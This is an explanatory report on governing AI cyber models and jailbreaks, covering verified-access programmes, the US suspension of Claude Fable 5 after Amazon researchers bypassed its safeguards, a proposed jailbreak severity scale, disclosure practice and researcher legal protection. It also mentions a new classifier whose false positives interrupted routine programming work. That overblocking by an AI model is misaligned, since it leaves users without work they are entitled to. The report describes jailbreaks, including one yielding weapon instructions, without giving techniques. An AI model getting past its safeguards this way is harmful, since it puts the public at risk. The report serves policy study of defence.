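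OpenAI started its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Its GPT-5.4-Cyber model refuses legitimate security work less often than the standard version and can analyse compiled software without the source code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In June, OpenAI began letting approved security companies build GPT-5.5, with the same reduced restrictions, into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI still prohibits verified users from creating malware, stealing data or testing systems without permission.

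### Who gets left out, and who decides

Verified access favours people who can document their work. Individuals, such as independent penetration testers, can't apply to Anthropic's Red Team tier. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply proof of recent work. OpenAI's life-science programme accepts only selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. A capable researcher at a poor university, or in a country where these companies do little business, may be unable to get access.

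Access can also depend on a user's country. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, while it worked with the US government to widen access. By June, the EU had already begun pushing for guaranteed access to Mythos for cyber defence, according to TNW's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*.

Anthropic replies that defenders can benefit without using the model directly. It has put Mythos into a product that scans customers' code, and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes plans to build the model into existing security tools. In October, the company also began offering free, regular scans to open-source projects and on-site engineers to operators of critical infrastructure (Anthropic, 2026). These measures help people whose software needs checking, but not a researcher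 who wants to try a new idea. Anthropic also concedes that Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough, despite the many flaws its partners found.

Getting verified is easy for some individuals. Claude blocked one researcher's work in the morning, and Anthropic had approved them by the afternoon, according to a first-hand account on AppSec Santa (2026). But LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes approval as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters. Security firms may find this surveillance hard to accept because their work often involves clients' secrets. Anthropic exempts some customers from its data-retention rule and is developing a system that keeps the data on a customer's own cloud storage.

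Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the harder objection that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm that gets access may be able to build products that its rivals can't match, and the AI companies profit from the access they ration. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

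Published criteria are better than lobbying, and applicants rejected from Anthropic's programme can reapply after seven days. The US government helps review applications for the highest tier, so the company does not decide alone, though this is unlikely to reassure applicants in other countries. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. That body could answer the objection if it also heard appeals from people refused access, but Anthropic has not proposed this.

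## Who judges how serious a jailbreak is, and who acts on it?

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer normally decides how serious it is and what to do about it. In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic by restricting access to Claude Fable 5 over a bypass that the company considered minor. The two sides had no common measure of severity and no agreed procedure for settling the dispute.

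### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government several times about the planned release, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to share a report by its researchers, who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

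Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The formal directive, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. Fable 5 was offline for everyone by about 10 p.m. because Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality.

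Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from unnamed sources. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

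Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It repeated Amazon's work on other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could do the same. On the day of the directive, Anthropic had warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because every company's safeguards have such weaknesses. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

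The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's results were not dangerous in themselves. It is weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because someone else might have used it to get more out of Fable 5 than Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but Anthropic was judging its own product.

Many security specialists took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. SC Media says it asked them to lift the directive. More than 40 people had signed by the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The signatories argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers. Two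 days later nearly 150 people had signed, and Stamos said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

One signatory, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had read the report on the jailbreak. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask, and that the model had done what it was meant to do. Her opinion carries more weight than a signature alone, although Anthropic chose to show her the report. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an article quoted by Willison (2026).

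### An unusual use of export law

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access the models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

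Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. A rule about particular countries' intelligence services is also an odd basis for excluding every foreigner. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the directive.

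On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, to US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. This makes sense if the government trusted the selected users more than the guardrails.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier also produced more false positives, which interrupted programmers doing routine work. If weaker models really could do everything in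 Amazon's report, the classifier prevented little harm.

The government treated OpenAI differently a few days later. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the White House approved a wider release on 8 July. OpenAI disclosed AISI's universal jailbreaks in the system card it published the next day. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the security research project disclose.io, calls these jailbreaks arguably worse than Amazon's finding, because they went well beyond identifying vulnerabilities.

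The cases differ somewhat, because AISI had inside access and OpenAI made repairs before the launch. Even so, the severity of the jailbreaks can't explain why one model went offline and the other went on sale. The government may have cared more about how capable each model was, or how much its developer cooperated.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It had worked on the draft with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The model for it was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and a jailbreak's level depends on four scores:

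| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
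| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | It is already public |

The calculation begins with capability gain. In simplified form:

if gain = 0, the level is CJS-0 and scoring stops

otherwise, the level depends on gain + breadth + ease + discoverability

An assessor can raise the resulting level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon or if it has already revealed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. If each were five times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

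Capability gain also depends on how reliable the answers are. If a jailbroken model reports 50 possible flaws and only two are real, an attacker needs expertise to find those two, so the gain is smaller. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes the draft's examples of the highest and lowest ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while one that produces a harmless attack example found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

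The draft illustrates its starting rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month and no other tool could have. The attacker would have gained a way, unknown to anyone else, into a vast number of systems, so the jailbreak would have scored highly for capability gain. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, its output is essentially the same, but the attacker gains nothing because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. Capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak is a CJS-0 even if the technique is public and works every time.

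By the same rule, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would probably be a CJS-0, if Anthropic's tests on weaker models were right. Anthropic helped write the scale, and that rating would support its side of the dispute. The rule isn't wrong for that reason, but it is a good reason for someone else to check the scores.

### A falling baseline

The baseline for capability gain is whatever attackers can already use, so a jailbreak's score falls as other models improve. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as Barry estimated, a jailbreak rated critical in June could score zero by the following January, even if no one has fixed it and an attacker could do as much damage with it as before.

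This is reasonable for a developer deciding what to repair first. If attackers can download a model that does the same job, blocking the jailbreak won't stop them. But a falling score could mislead a government that wants to know how much danger the public faces, since the score may have fallen only because more models now pose the same danger.

If an assessor's baseline includes what a badly guarded rival such as Grok 4.5 will do once jailbroken, one company's poor guardrails make jailbreaks of every other model look less serious. It would be better for assessors to report two scores, one measured against existing tools and one for the harm the output could do on its own.

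Other scoring systems treat the spread of a weakness in the opposite way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a jailbreak up to 10 points:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. The other two terms cover how easily it adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the results are. A technique that works on every company's model gets four points for that alone. The same fact could lower its score on Anthropic's scale if it meant attackers could already get equal help elsewhere. 0DIN's score is more useful for finding weaknesses shared across the industry, while Anthropic's is more useful for estimating how much a particular jailbreak adds to the help attackers can already get.

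### Who should do the scoring?

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* supports a common severity scale but objects to leaving it with the companies whose models it rates, which it compares to software vendors keeping the scores for their own flaws. It favors an established industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security weaknesses. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general, and the newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project.

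Anthropic's partners have differing interests, since Amazon both helped draft the scale and reported the jailbreak that led to it. The rule that assessors can only raise a score also makes it harder for a company to play down a finding. But the rule gives little protection if the company's own testers have already scored capability gain at zero. Outsiders would struggle to check that judgement, because they would need an unguarded version of the model and a fair test of its rivals.

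Resilient Cyber's other criticism is that a technique's rating on the scale doesn't depend on where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Software security has had this problem for years. According to the newsletter, one study found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, and the US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on those scores. Under the replacement method, deadlines also depend on whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed.

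*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and judge how severe they are. Three of its four criteria resemble Anthropic's: how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the results are and how many people can obtain it. The fourth, "depth", is whether it works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task by an agent. Depth is a useful addition because an attack on a network needs many steps. According to CNAS, in tests before Fable 5's launch AISI took hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to agents' tasks.

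Under this proposal, the response would depend on the assessment, from a patch to identity checks or, at the extreme, a shutdown. In June the government went almost directly to a shutdown while the severity was still in dispute. A standing process would have let CAISI run the comparison with weaker models before the order instead of after it. But officials can have political reasons to score a jailbreak high or low, so they too would need to publish their criteria.

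In late November Anthropic's page still described the CJS scale as an early draft.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Severity scores are only useful if people report the jailbreaks they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that most researchers have no safe way to report them. They found in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

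Both authors have a personal interest in the subject. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. His screenshots included partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. Gleave's contacts at the companies listen to him, but they dispute how severe his findings are and decide for themselves when to fix them.

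OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the work by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from revealing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. The agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

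Keeping a jailbreak secret makes sense until the company has a fix. After that, secrecy protects the company's reputation more than the public, and it keeps outsiders from learning how often guardrails fail or how long fixes take.

Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it launched after the suspension, is much more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an agreement, publish it after settling the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open here than with weapons because the government had pressured it, not because the danger was greater. Another possible reason is that security researchers are used to publishing their findings, whereas few people think instructions for a biological weapon should ever become public. But that concern would justify hiding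 the model's answers, not the existence of a jailbreak.

An open channel also needs someone to answer the reports. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article from 5 December, relays a researcher's complaint that Anthropic does not reply to emails about a jailbreak that still works. In July, the researcher and collaborators from the CERT team at the Software Engineering Institute had described several ways around the protections on Anthropic's chatbots. This is only the researcher's account, but it resembles Barton-Cooper's experience with SpaceXAI.

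Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks from its programme, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It asks users to report bad answers through the product instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found that they could report a single answer but not describe a technique, and they found no promise that anyone would act on a report. They also dispute Google's reason, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 supports their view for techniques that a classifier can recognise, but Google's argument is stronger for weaknesses in the model's own training.

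Pliny the Liberator usually posts jailbreaks publicly, but in July 2026 withheld a technique that Pliny claimed was universal. This kept the technique from attackers but also prevented the public from checking the claim.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would check such claims. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard, warn every affected company at once, and let the researcher publish after a limited period. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for software flaws since 1988. In July researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's process. FLARE-AI still depends on companies choosing to respond, and they may have a reason not to. Legal scholars have warned that a record of known dangers could help people who later sue a developer for negligence.

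### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a guardrail usually means asking for forbidden material, which violates the company's usage policy. The company could then close the researcher's account or take legal action. Security programmes often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue people who act in good faith and follow certain rules. But many companies explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes, so the promise may not cover them.

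In the United States, safe harbours depend on how courts interpret the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids access to a computer without authorisation. An appeal involving Amazon and the AI company Perplexity may affect that interpretation. The court has to consider whether it is illegal for an AI agent to use a customer's Amazon account with the customer's permission but against Amazon's rules. According to *Policy Pulse*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr thinks an agent acting for the account's owner should count as authorised, but considers the question unsettled. A ruling for Amazon could make research that uses AI agents riskier, even when the researcher owns the account.

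British researchers have been asking for a defence in the Computer Misuse Act. As of July that reform had stalled, and researchers' advocates said the proposed defence would not cover bug bounty work or writing code to prove that a flaw exists. The cybersecurity bill then before Parliament dealt with network resilience and would not have helped the researchers.

### What the law asks of guardrails

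Of the main rules for AI developers, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals most directly with jailbreaks. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, and the code lists jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. It does not specify how many hours a guardrail must survive or what attack success rate is acceptable. METR (2025) based a sample safety framework for an imaginary developer mainly on this chapter, with placeholders for parts that a real company would have to fill in. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

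California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish. It doesn't set a minimum strength for guardrails, so a company with a modest plan can comply more easily than one with an ambitious plan. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law defines these incidents mainly by serious harm or a loss of control. A jailbreak that a researcher finds and reports before anyone misuses it would not normally count as one.

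Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to a company's tests could check claims such as Anthropic's 99% figure, which outsiders currently cannot verify.

The US executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), addresses models' capabilities rather than the strength of their guardrails. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the NSA's director to decide which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order creates a clearing house for software vulnerabilities, but none for jailbreaks. It also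 states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. One person familiar with the episode described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime", and an official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Anthropic has since promised to let government testers examine its safeguards as well as its models before major releases. This goes beyond what the order calls for, but it is voluntary and covers only one company. The order also sets no standard for testers to judge whether a guardrail is strong enough.
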